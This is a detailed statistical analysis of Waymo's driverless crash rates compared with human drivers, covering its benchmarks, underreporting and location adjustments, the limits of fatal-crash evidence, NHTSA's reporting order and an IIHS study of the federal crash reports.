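By June 2026, Waymo had driven far enough to detect a halving of every measure in the table except fatal crashes. Only the any-injury benchmark is corrected for underreporting. Without that correction, the distances for any-injury crashes would be about 10 million and 3.3 million miles, which the fleet passed long ago. The choice of benchmark matters much more for fatal crashes. At the national rate, an 80% reduction would be hard to detect before the middle of 2027, but at the weighted rate, Waymo should be able to detect one at about its current mileage.

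The formula is an approximation, so exact probabilities are a useful check. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have been in about 5 fatal crashes at the national surface-street rate, or about 8 at the weighted rate. By the usual statistical standard, a fleet could show it was safer than the national rate only if it had been in no fatal crashes, and safer than the weighted rate only if it had been in two or fewer.

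More data on human drivers would not help much, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the self-driving fleet's smaller data set. Waymo shows this with an earlier airbag result of 34 crashes in 71.1 million miles. Once the human benchmark covers more than 100 million miles, adding billions more makes almost no difference to the confidence interval. For a fleet with only two or three fatal crashes, the interval is very wide even if the human rate is known precisely.

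### The dispute over deaths

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, has long objected to Waymo's message that its cars are already saving lives. He calls the message "hype" in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, written when Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. He calculated that, at 5 to 7 miles per ride, the company would need about 20 years without a death to cover 300 million miles and show that it was no worse than an average human driver.

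Waymo grew quickly and covered the distance far sooner, but Koopman's point did not depend on how soon that happened. Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative who writes about transport, reports that Koopman now estimates a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles. Zipper also says that nobody yet knows whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers.

Zipper's article includes a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, that compares a count of vehicles in fatal crashes with a count of deaths. Waymo had two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one per 64 million, while Americans drive around 80 million miles per death, which makes Waymo look worse. When both rates count vehicles in fatal crashes, Waymo's was about 16 per billion miles, slightly below the national surface-street benchmark of 18.0 and well below the rates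 for its main cities.

Neither result is strong evidence, however, because with only two crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the fleet's true rate runs from one fatal crash per 524 million miles to one per 18 million. Raifman agrees with Koopman that Waymo has not driven far enough for clear conclusions.

A 2026 dispute in New York had the same problem, even though the crash rate at issue included serious injuries as well as deaths. A report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of such crashes at 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, one incident made up a third of the statistical case. If the case rests on three crashes, removing that one would lower the ratio to 1.0.

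Waymo does not claim a separate result for deaths. Trent Victor, its director of safety research, told Zipper that the fleet had not yet driven far enough to support a statistical conclusion about fatal crashes alone. The company has published its fatal-crash benchmarks in advance and says it will report the comparison when it calculates that a difference could be detectable. Publishing the benchmarks early is sensible, because a company that chose its benchmark after seeing the deaths could pick one that made its cars look safer.

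In the meantime, Waymo points to other evidence. Its system is designed not to speed and cannot drive drunk, and the company requires passengers to wear seat belts, so Waymo argues that it should avoid many common causes of road deaths. It also cites its simulations of past fatal crashes and its low rate of serious injuries. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* relies mainly on the injury rate, which it puts at about a tenth of the rate for human drivers. One person interviewed for the article agreed that outside researchers would be more credible than Waymo's own, but noted that the data are public and "no one else has picked up the baton".

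Much of the disagreement is about whether serious injuries can stand in for deaths. There is good reason to think they can, at least partly, because Waymo's category of serious injury or worse includes fatal crashes. A fleet's fatal crash rate therefore cannot exceed its rate for the whole category. Nationally, about one in six of the vehicles in this category were in fatal crashes. If a fleet's true rate for the category were a tenth of the human rate, its fatal crash rate would be lower than that of human drivers even if all its crashes in the category were fatal.

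But Waymo's serious crashes are also few, about three through June 2026. The upper end of the confidence interval for three crashes is about 32 per billion miles, slightly above the weighted benchmark of 29 fatal crashes per billion miles. If every serious crash were fatal and the true rate were at the top of its range, the fleet would be no better than human drivers. That is very unlikely, but the injury result alone doesn't quite prove a reduction in deaths.

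Less severe crashes are weaker evidence about deaths, because fatal crashes tend to be of different kinds. Scanlon and colleagues found that front-to-rear collisions made up 45 to 53% of the vehicles in police-reported freeway crashes, but only 9 to 23% of those in fatal ones. Single-vehicle crashes made up 6 to 12% of the vehicles in police-reported crashes and 21 to 26% of those in fatal ones. The Waymo researchers warn that performance in mild crashes may not predict performance in severe ones. For example, a car that is excellent at avoiding minor collisions in traffic might still have trouble avoiding a pedestrian on a dark road.

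Empty cars also complicate the comparison. About half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers, and the cars never have a driver who could be hurt. Koopman therefore expects a robotaxi to cause only a third as much harm to its occupants as a regular taxi, even if both drive equally well. Waymo replies that its injury counts include people outside the car, and that airbag crashes, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside, show a similar reduction. This is a reasonable reply for injuries overall, but it leaves unclear how much of any future reduction in deaths will come from better driving and how much from empty seats.

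Critics also question whether miles driven on older software should count. Waymo updates its software often, and Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major changes, since a bad update could make a safe car dangerous. Waymo says it tests every major update rigorously before release. Resetting the count each time would make it practically impossible to measure deaths, because no version would drive far enough. Pooling miles across versions is the only workable choice, but the result describes an average of past versions and may not describe the current one.

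Even a proven reduction in deaths per mile would not guarantee fewer deaths in total. Zipper gives the example of automated cars that are 20% safer but increase total driving by 30%, which would raise the number of crashes by 4%. This objection is serious for a small improvement but weakens as the improvement grows. If automated cars crashed 80% less often per mile, they would have to drive five times as far as the human-driven cars they replaced before crashes increased.

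Koopman expects that nobody will know the net effect for years, and thinks that people will judge robotaxis one incident at a time until then. If Waymo drives roughly 200 million miles a year, about its pace in the first half of 2026, it would reach his 2 billion miles in early 2035. In 2032 it would have enough miles to detect a fatal crash rate half the national rate for surface streets. If the benchmark is instead the rate weighted to its cities, it would have enough in 2029. Waymo will reach all of these distances sooner if its fleet keeps growing.

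## Waymo's three levels of severity

Waymo cannot yet show a difference in deaths, so its public safety page, the Safety Impact Data Hub, compares its cars with human drivers on three measures of more common crashes. Through June 2026, the cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer airbag crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers that covered the first 56.7 million driverless miles.

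### How a crash enters each count

Waymo counts its own cars' crashes starting from the federal crash reports, which must include every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag. It keeps only crashes in which its car was in traffic, not parked, and made contact with something. For human drivers, it uses state databases of police reports.

Waymo counts one of its own crashes as an any-injury crash if the federal report alleges an injury to anyone, inside or outside the Waymo. For human drivers, it counts crashes in which police recorded an injury, then raises the rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Since October 2024, Waymo has also counted crashes whose reports mention an injury of unknown severity. The release notes from Waymo (2025) describe a borderline case in which a rider fell off a minibike and the riderless bike tumbled into a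 Waymo's lane and hit the car. The only injury came from the fall, but Waymo counts the crash because police databases would.

A crash counts as an airbag crash if an airbag deploys in any vehicle involved. Waymo's staff also check video for airbag deployments in third vehicles, which the federal form does not cover. A second version of the measure counts only crashes in which an airbag deploys in the Waymo.

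Counting serious-injury crashes takes an extra step because the federal form grades injuries as minor, moderate or serious, and these grades do not match KABCO. Waymo requests the police report and counts the crash if the officer graded anyone A or K. This is a good choice because police officers then grade injuries in both Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes on the same scale.

According to Waymo's definitions, the company requests the police report only if the federal report lists the injury as serious or fatal. A police officer would grade a broken arm as an A, but an operator might reasonably call it moderate, and Waymo would then not look up the police grade. If a police report has not arrived by publication, Waymo marks the crash "unknown". Both practices can lower Waymo's count of serious crashes, but they don't affect the human benchmark.

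### Fitting the benchmark to Waymo's streets

The human benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, and excludes freeways. Waymo then adjusts it for where in each area its cars drive. It divides the map into cells of about half a square mile, works out the human crash rate in each, and averages the rates in proportion to its own miles:

benchmark = sum over all cells of (share of Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell)

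Suppose human drivers do 90% of their driving in suburbs, where they have 1 crash per million miles, and 10% downtown, where they have 5. Their average is 1.4 crashes per million miles. A taxi fleet that does half its driving downtown should be compared with a rate of 3.0, because human drivers would average that if they also did half their driving downtown.

The adjustment makes Waymo look better. When Waymo introduced it in October 2024, the airbag benchmark rose 18%, from 1.45 to 1.71 per million miles, and the any-injury benchmark rose 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84. If the same ratios still hold, removing the adjustment would lower the current reductions, both 82%, to about 79% for airbag crashes and 77% for any-injury crashes. There is a good case for keeping it, since taxis go where the passengers are. Waymo publishes the miles and human crash counts for each cell so others can repeat the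 calculation.

The human data are also getting old. Most are from 2022, and American roads have become less deadly in the last few years. If human drivers now had 10% fewer injury crashes per mile than the benchmark assumes, Waymo's reduction would be 80%.

### Results through June 2026

The results below for the three main measures and the narrower airbag measure cover 271.3 million driverless miles. The counts are calculated from the percentages and the number of crashes Waymo says its cars avoided.

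| Crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag, in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 | 437 |
| Airbag, in the Waymo or benchmark vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | – | – |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 | 58 |

The two airbag measures differ because about five in six of Waymo's airbag crashes involved airbags only in other vehicles, compared with about a third for human drivers. Waymo leads with the 82% figure instead of the 95% one. The 82% figure is the better measure of harm because it includes people in the other cars.

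The results vary a good deal by city:

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo, any-injury rate | Human, any-injury rate | Any-injury reduction | Airbag reduction | Waymo's serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 77% | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 84% | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 77% | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 90% | 0 |
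| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 92% | 0 |

Most of this variation comes from the human drivers' crash rates. Waymo's injury rate in its worst city is 1.7 times the rate in its best; for the human benchmark, the ratio is 3.4. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected at human rates. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction in any-injury crashes would be about 73%.

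San Francisco's benchmark also has an unusually high ratio of injury crashes to airbag crashes, at 3.5 to 1 against 1.5 to 1 in Phoenix. Crowded streets probably explain some of this, since a car can hurt a pedestrian without setting off an airbag, but police in the two cities may also differ in how readily they record minor injuries. The airbag measure doesn't depend on how police record injuries, and Waymo's reductions in airbag crashes vary less between cities.

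### Three serious crashes

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on very few observed crashes. Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than expected. Dividing 55 by the unrounded reduction of 94.82% gives 58 expected crashes, which leaves 3 observed.

The city percentages give the same count. The reduction is 89.50% in Phoenix, which fits one crash against 9.5 expected, and 93.86% in San Francisco, which fits two crashes against 32.6 expected. The other areas had none. Waymo's downloadable data include the count for each area and a confidence interval, which Waymo calculates with the exact Poisson method, the standard one for small counts.

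For three crashes, the method works like this. The upper limit is the expected number at which a fleet would have only a 2.5% chance of three crashes or fewer, which is 8.77. The lower limit is the number at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of three or more, which is 0.62. In terms of the reduction:

1 − 8.77 / 57.9 = 85%

1 − 0.62 / 57.9 = 99%

So the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Missing crashes could affect the estimate more than chance. If three serious crashes were missing because they had been misgraded or were waiting for a police report, the reduction would be 90%. If nine were missing, it would be 79%. Dozens would have to be missing for Waymo's rate to match the human one.

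The figures for single cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. In Austin, that chance would be about 3%. Of the three cities, only Los Angeles had enough expected crashes, about ten, for zero to be strong evidence.

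Waymo's headline reduction in serious crashes has grown, but the cars have not necessarily become safer. The reduction was 92.11% through December 2025, which matches three crashes against 38 expected. By March 2026 it was 94%, or 47 fewer crashes than expected (Waymo, 2026), which again implies about three crashes. The fleet therefore drove another 100 million miles between the two figures with no new serious crash on record. At its earlier rate, it would have had about 1.8 serious crashes over that distance, and the chance of having none would have been 17%. The most recent crashes are also the most likely to be still awaiting a police report.

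These counts include crashes that the Waymo did nothing to cause. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* describes the only crash that Waymo had, at the time, classified as causing a serious injury. A car fleeing the police in San Francisco sideswiped two vehicles, one of them a Waymo, then drove onto the sidewalk and hit two pedestrians. Nobody in the Waymo was hurt. Counting such crashes is fair because the human benchmark also ignores fault.

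### Why deaths and serious injuries share a category

Waymo does not yet report deaths separately, but it includes fatal crashes in all its measures.

A category of serious injuries alone could be badly misleading, because a crash leaves it when someone dies. Imagine a fleet that has few serious crashes, most of them fatal:

| Worst injury in the crash | Human drivers | Fleet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
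| Serious (A) | 50 | 5 | −90% |
| Fatal (K) | 10 | 15 | +50% |
| Serious or fatal | 60 | 20 | −67% |

Anyone who counted only grade A crashes would conclude that the fleet was 90% safer, although it had 50% more fatal crashes. The figure would also improve whenever a crash killed someone who would otherwise have been seriously injured. Pooling fatal and grade A crashes removes this effect, but in this example the pooled figure still shows a large improvement. Readers can detect the rise in deaths only if the operator also publishes the number of fatal crashes.

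If the two fatal crashes that Zipper counted are both among Waymo's three serious ones, two-thirds of the crashes in that category were fatal, compared with about one-sixth for human drivers nationally. With only three crashes, this could easily be chance. If each had a one-in-six chance of being fatal, at least two would be fatal about 7% of the time. The fatal share would be worth watching as the count grows, and listing deaths separately would make that easier, even if the numbers were too small for a statistical test.

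### The correction for unreported injuries

Waymo corrects for underreporting only in the any-injury benchmark. Multiplying that benchmark, 3.77, by 0.681, the share of injury crashes reported to the police, removes the correction and gives 2.57. Against this lower benchmark, Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%, and in Los Angeles it falls from 65% to 49%.

| Any-injury benchmark | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
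|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without the location adjustment (estimate) | 2.92 | 77% |
| Without the underreporting correction | 2.57 | 74% |
| Without either (estimate) | 1.99 | 66% |

Some correction is surely right, but its size is uncertain, and Waymo acknowledges that there is no straightforward way to calculate a confidence interval for the 32%. Even in the row of the table least favorable to Waymo, its rate is about a third of the human rate.

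The underreporting correction matters more when Waymo converts the percentage into a number of people. In September 2026 Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, assuming that each of 841 avoided crashes would have hurt at least one person. But the number of avoided crashes is itself an estimate. Without the correction, the estimate would be about 697 injury crashes for human drivers, of which Waymo's cars would have avoided 514. "At least" is therefore wrong, although the true number of people may well be higher than 841 if many of the crashes would have hurt several people.

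Correcting for underreporting would hardly change the result for serious injuries. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that police records miss only 6.3% of people with MAIS 3 injuries. Applying that share to the benchmark would raise the expected number of serious crashes from 58 to 62, and the reduction would still be 95%. No estimate exists of how many airbag crashes go unreported, so Waymo does not adjust that benchmark either. If some human airbag crashes do go unreported, the 82% reduction is slightly too low.

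### Dropping the milder crashes

The hub also used to feature police-reported crashes. In June 2025, Waymo replaced them on the page with serious injuries but kept the police-reported results in the downloadable data. Waymo explained in its release notes that the remaining measures are more directly about harm, and that police records in California systematically miss crashes with only property damage, which makes them hard to compare with those of other states.

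Waymo removed police-reported crashes, the measure on which its advantage had been smaller. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts an earlier comparison by Waymo's researchers, over 7.1 million miles, in which its cars had 80% fewer any-injury crashes than human drivers but only 55% fewer police-reported ones. The reasons Waymo gives for the removal are sound, although a sceptic could reasonably suspect that the smaller advantage influenced the decision. If California police fail to record minor crashes, the human rate there is too low, and the 55% probably understates the difference.

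A few months later, Waymo also stopped comparing its cars with human drivers on crashes that caused any property damage, because the federal reporting rules had changed. Until June 2025, operators had to report every crash that caused any damage. Now they must report a crash without injuries only if the damage exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. For example, Waymo must report a crash with $500 of damage if its car scrapes another car, but not if another driver scrapes the Waymo. No human crash database follows this rule, so Waymo's reports no longer have comparable human data.

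In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes with other vehicles or fixed objects, the collision changed the speed of each vehicle by less than 1 mile per hour. These crashes usually leave only dents and scratches, so excluding them makes little difference when judging safety.

### Rear-end and intersection crashes

Waymo also sorts its crashes by type. The groups in the table account for 167 of its roughly 183 any-injury crashes, and the reduction is statistically significant in every group. In a secondary crash, a vehicle becomes involved in a collision that began between other vehicles.

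| Type of any-injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | −85% |

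Intersections account for 389 of the 841 avoided crashes, or nearly half. At 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues had already found the same 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections (confidence interval 87% to 99%). They found no type of crash in which Waymo was significantly worse than human drivers.

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected from human drivers. The 48% has a simple possible explanation. In a two-car crash of this kind, one car strikes the other, and a car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being struck from behind. A fleet that never struck anyone but was struck as often as everybody else would have half the usual number of these crashes.

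The any-injury reduction for these crashes depends heavily on the underreporting correction and would be only about 24% without it. In that case, Waymo's cars might be getting hit from behind more often than other cars, perhaps because they brake when a human driver would not. Airbag crashes, which need no correction, support the simpler explanation. Waymo had 34 front-to-rear airbag crashes against 57 expected, or 41% fewer. It also had 9 head-on airbag crashes against 13 expected and 19 secondary airbag crashes against 30 expected, but neither difference is statistically significant.

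*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars from all operators with the mix among human drivers. If a fleet avoids intersection crashes better than other crashes, they should make up a smaller share of its total. The paper finds that its results agree with those of Waymo's researchers on intersection and single-vehicle crashes. Because the method uses no mileage data, it does not depend on Waymo's mileage figures, but it also cannot show whether a fleet crashes less often overall.

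### Objections to the comparison

The most obvious objection is that Waymo's own employees chose the measures, built the benchmarks and wrote the studies. Quartz (2026) reports that critics want more independent evaluations. Waymo replies that its methods have passed peer review, that federal law requires the crash reports, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. It credits two outsiders who wrote to it, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, with prompting some of the changes to its figures in the October 2024 release. That release added injuries of unknown severity, which worsened Waymo's results, and the location adjustment, which improved them.

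The mileage is harder to check. IIHS notes that companies don't have to report how far their cars drive, and that Waymo provides its driverless miles voluntarily. But if Waymo's cars crashed as often as human drivers, Waymo would have to overstate its miles more than fivefold to show an 82% reduction. IIHS also sorted the federal crash reports itself and found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers.

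Another objection is that the average for human drivers includes drunk, exhausted and reckless ones, which makes it easier to beat than the average for careful, sober drivers. Waymo answers that it compares its cars with the traffic they actually join, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. Both points are fair, but the first only addresses whether roads become safer, not whether a passenger is safer in a Waymo than with a careful friend. Still, even if sober drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, Waymo would have 64% fewer than they do.

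Professional drivers would be another natural benchmark for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers, but it counted crashes of every severity and had only about a million driverless miles from Waymo. Its human and automated groups had between 14.1 and 63.9 crashes per million miles, far above any benchmark based on police reports, because the count included many minor crashes. Waymo says no public data exist for comparing ride-hail drivers at the more serious levels.

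The hub's benchmarks also leave out freeways. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, and plans one once it has enough. Separating them makes sense because freeways have fewer crashes per mile, so adding freeway miles to the fleet's total but not to the benchmark would make the fleet look safer than it is. But this means the 82% can't be applied to freeway driving, where speeds are higher. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV tried to get around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain and declined to go to the hospital. The crash could easily have killed them, but their injuries would be only a C on the KABCO scale.

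Koopman's objection to counting miles driven on older software applies to these figures too. Waymo points out that recent miles dominate the total, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' systems when they study features such as automatic braking. The fleet drove 37% of its total miles in the first half of 2026. A rough calculation from the published December and June totals, assuming the benchmark stayed about the same, gives a reduction over those newer miles of about 83% for any-injury crashes and 80% for airbag crashes. The average therefore seems to describe the recent software quite well, though it would not reveal a bad update that Waymo corrected within a few weeks.

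Pooling also means that the result reflects the safety of the whole service, including mechanical failures. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reports that a front wheel came off a Waymo in Austin one night in May, and that the passenger suffered a minor injury. The software had made no error, but the injury is still relevant to how safe the service is for passengers.

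## The insurance institute's sorting of federal crash reports

Most of the evidence on Waymo's safety comes from Waymo, so a comparison by outsiders is especially useful. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made one for IIHS in *Rise of the machines*. They used the same federal crash reports that Waymo uses, but read them one by one and kept only the crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They discarded most of the reports, because the federal rules cover many bumps and scrapes that police records would never include.

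### What operators must report

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in 2021 to find defects in automated vehicles, not to compare them with human drivers. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines a crash as any physical impact with a road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. A car can count as involved in a crash without touching anything, if someone alleges that its braking or steering contributed to a collision between others. The order applies if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so an operator must file a report even if a test driver took over at the last moment.

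Operators have five days to report a crash in which:

- someone dies or goes to the hospital for treatment
- an airbag deploys in any vehicle
- any vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist
- a tow truck takes any vehicle away

The tow-away rule does not apply to supervised driver assistance. Less severe crashes of automated vehicles go into a monthly report. Operators can't wait to verify a crash before reporting it, because a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story is enough to start the reporting period. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost an operator up to $27,874 per violation per day.

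Under this broad definition, a scraped undercarriage counted as a crash. Teoh and colleagues cite a report of an automated car that scraped its underside while turning left into a parking lot. The operator filed it because the car had touched property and there was damage. A human driver would probably have driven on without reporting it.

### How the 2025 amendment broke the series

The June 2025 amendment exempted operators from reporting most crashes in which another vehicle strikes the automated car and causes no more than $1,000 of damage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, explains that the agency wanted to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated car, because these minor crashes seldom help its investigators find defects. By the order's wording,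 an operator would still have to report a car scraping its undercarriage, because the definition of a crash stayed the same and no other vehicle is involved.

The exemption could remove a large share of the reports. Teoh and colleagues sorted 736 crashes from before the change. In 528 of them (72%), the automated car was not the striking vehicle and the crash was, in their judgement, too minor for a police report. Some of these would still be reportable because repairs would cost more than $1,000. Even so, a fall in the number of reports after June 2025 would be weak evidence that the cars had become safer. NHTSA publishes the data from before and after the change in separate files on its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

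The change made Waymo drop its comparison on crashes with any property damage. This was a small loss, because Waymo (2025) in its release notes calls the human benchmark for these crashes the least trustworthy one it uses.

Waymo expects its counts of injury and airbag crashes to be unaffected. This is probably right for the more severe crashes, but the order, as worded, does not require a report for every crash with a mild injury. Suppose another driver bumps a stationary Waymo, causing $600 of damage and giving the passenger a sore neck, and nobody goes to the hospital. None of the five-day criteria apply, and the damage is too low to require a monthly report. Waymo might report such crashes anyway. If it did not, its any-injury count would miss some front-to-rear crashes, the type that makes up almost half of that count.

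In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA declined to make operators report their mileage. It said that the order was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons and that the agency could ask for mileage during an investigation. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which may give researchers another chance to argue for mileage reporting.

### From 1,692 records to 159 crashes

Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records from all operators of automated vehicles, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, because operators filed updates and sometimes two companies had to report the same crash. For example, General Motors repeated the reports of Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned, and the contractor that handled Waymo's test drivers repeated some of Waymo's. After removing the duplicates, they had 977 incidents.

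The researchers then excluded 239 incidents for at least one of three reasons. A person was driving in 107, 88 happened off public roads, in places such as parking garages, and 76 weren't really crashes, such as when a car ran over small debris or a parking gate came down on it. They also excluded two reports with too little description to judge, which left 736 crashes.

For each crash, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Because of the sensors, they did not rely on repair costs or tows alone. They counted every crash in which an airbag deployed, but usually left out crashes in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each crash, and all three discussed any that remained in dispute.

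They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. They kept the 159 "yes" and "maybe" crashes, or 22%. The share they kept rose with the severity of the impact. They kept 7% of backing crashes but 72% of those in which one car hit the side of another at a right angle. They kept 14% of crashes in which the automated car was stationary but 55% of those in which it was travelling at 45 miles per hour or more.

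The institute's treatment of injuries may be slightly too favorable to automated cars. Of the 75 crashes with a minor, moderate or serious injury, the institute kept 41 and dropped 34. The dropped crashes were 45% of the total, more than the estimated 32% of injury crashes that human drivers fail to report.

To check their sorting, the researchers looked at whether the federal reports mentioned police involvement. They found it in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes. They took this as a sign that their method was conservative and that the police might hear of even fewer crashes than they had kept. The totals don't support this. The "no" group is so large that 16% of it is about 92 crashes. Adding the other two groups gives about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 the researchers kept. Officers don't write a report for every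 crash they attend, so the researchers didn't necessarily keep too few, but the check doesn't show that they kept too many.

### Waymo's crash rate after the sorting

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the authors could calculate a rate only for Waymo. Its cars had 64 of the 159 crashes while driving without a human driver, over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways, was 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%).

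The result depends on the sorting, as the counts for Waymo's driverless cars show:

| Crashes counted | Number | Rate per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes before judging severity | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

For Waymo to match the human crash rate, the institute would have had to keep 203 of the 372 crashes in the federal data, more than three times as many as it did. Counting all 372 would make Waymo appear to crash almost twice as often as human drivers, whose rate comes from police records. If the institute had kept the crashes with police involvement, and if the proportions for all operators hold for Waymo, there would be about 83 and Waymo's rate would still be 59% lower than the human rate. The exact percentage is uncertain, but mistakes in judging which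 crashes to keep are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

The study found that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate, based on 14 Waymo crashes. Another seven Waymo crashes were listed with unknown injuries. Even if all seven hurt someone, and none of the human crashes with unknown injuries did, the reduction would be 72%. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the period, but at the human rate it would have had only about one, so this is not evidence about its death rate.

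These results are close to Waymo's, although the method is quite different. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes to the human benchmark, while Teoh and colleagues exclude automated-vehicle crashes that people would not report. They also don't weight the human benchmark by the streets where Waymo drives. They still depend on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions.

The study also offers evidence on whether other drivers rear-end Waymo's cars unusually often. In two-car crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles rear-ended a Waymo 13 times, 40% below the rate for human-driven cars, although the confidence interval just includes no difference. There is no sign that Waymo's braking causes its cars to be rear-ended more often than human-driven cars.

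### Why San Francisco's figures differ

The study found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there in about half a million miles. Waymo's hub, by contrast, shows its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, in San Francisco.

| San Francisco comparison | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
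|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS study, all police-reportable crashes | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% |
| IIHS study, injury crashes | 0.31 | 1.28 | 76% |
| Waymo's hub, any-injury, without the underreporting correction | 0.67 | 4.57 | 85% |
| Waymo's hub, any-injury, as published | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

Crash severity explains much of the difference. When the IIHS researchers count only injury crashes in the same period and area, the reduction rises from 35% to 76%.

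Part of this rise probably comes from the property-damage crashes missing from California's police records. Consistent with this, the IIHS figures show that 53% of the crash involvements in San Francisco-area police records included an injury or death, compared with 44% in Los Angeles, 41% in Austin and 29% in Phoenix, where Arizona's lower damage threshold brings more minor crashes into the records. If San Francisco had the same share as Austin, where the damage threshold is also $1,000, its human crash rate would be 3.10 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 50% instead of 35%.

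The choice of benchmark also matters. Waymo's injury rate is higher on the hub than in the study because the hub counts every alleged injury. But the hub's human rate is more than five times the study's. The hub's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of 1.47, which leaves a factor of about 3.6 still to explain.

Most of that factor probably comes from location. The study's benchmark covers the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and the surrounding suburbs, while Waymo's uses county data and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. That weighting raises the benchmark by 29% across all of Waymo's cities combined, but Waymo's earlier release notes (2025) give no separate figure for San Francisco. Problems with the data may also contribute. Many California crash records lacked coordinates, so the IIHS researchers had to match them by place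 name and may have missed some. The federal estimate of human mileage in the area also rose by more than a quarter in 2024, which the researchers suspect was an error or a change in reporting. If the estimate is too high, the human crash rate comes out too low and Waymo looks worse by comparison.

The hub's rate for Waymo is 64% lower than the study's human injury rate after that rate is corrected for underreporting. The gap between 64% and 90% therefore comes from the choice of benchmark area and any problems in the data. Waymo's benchmark is the better match for a taxi service that worked mostly within the city during the study, because crowded streets tend to have more injury crashes per mile than suburbs. The IIHS researchers acknowledge the mismatch but consider the wider region a reasonable comparison, and its boundaries are easier to define.

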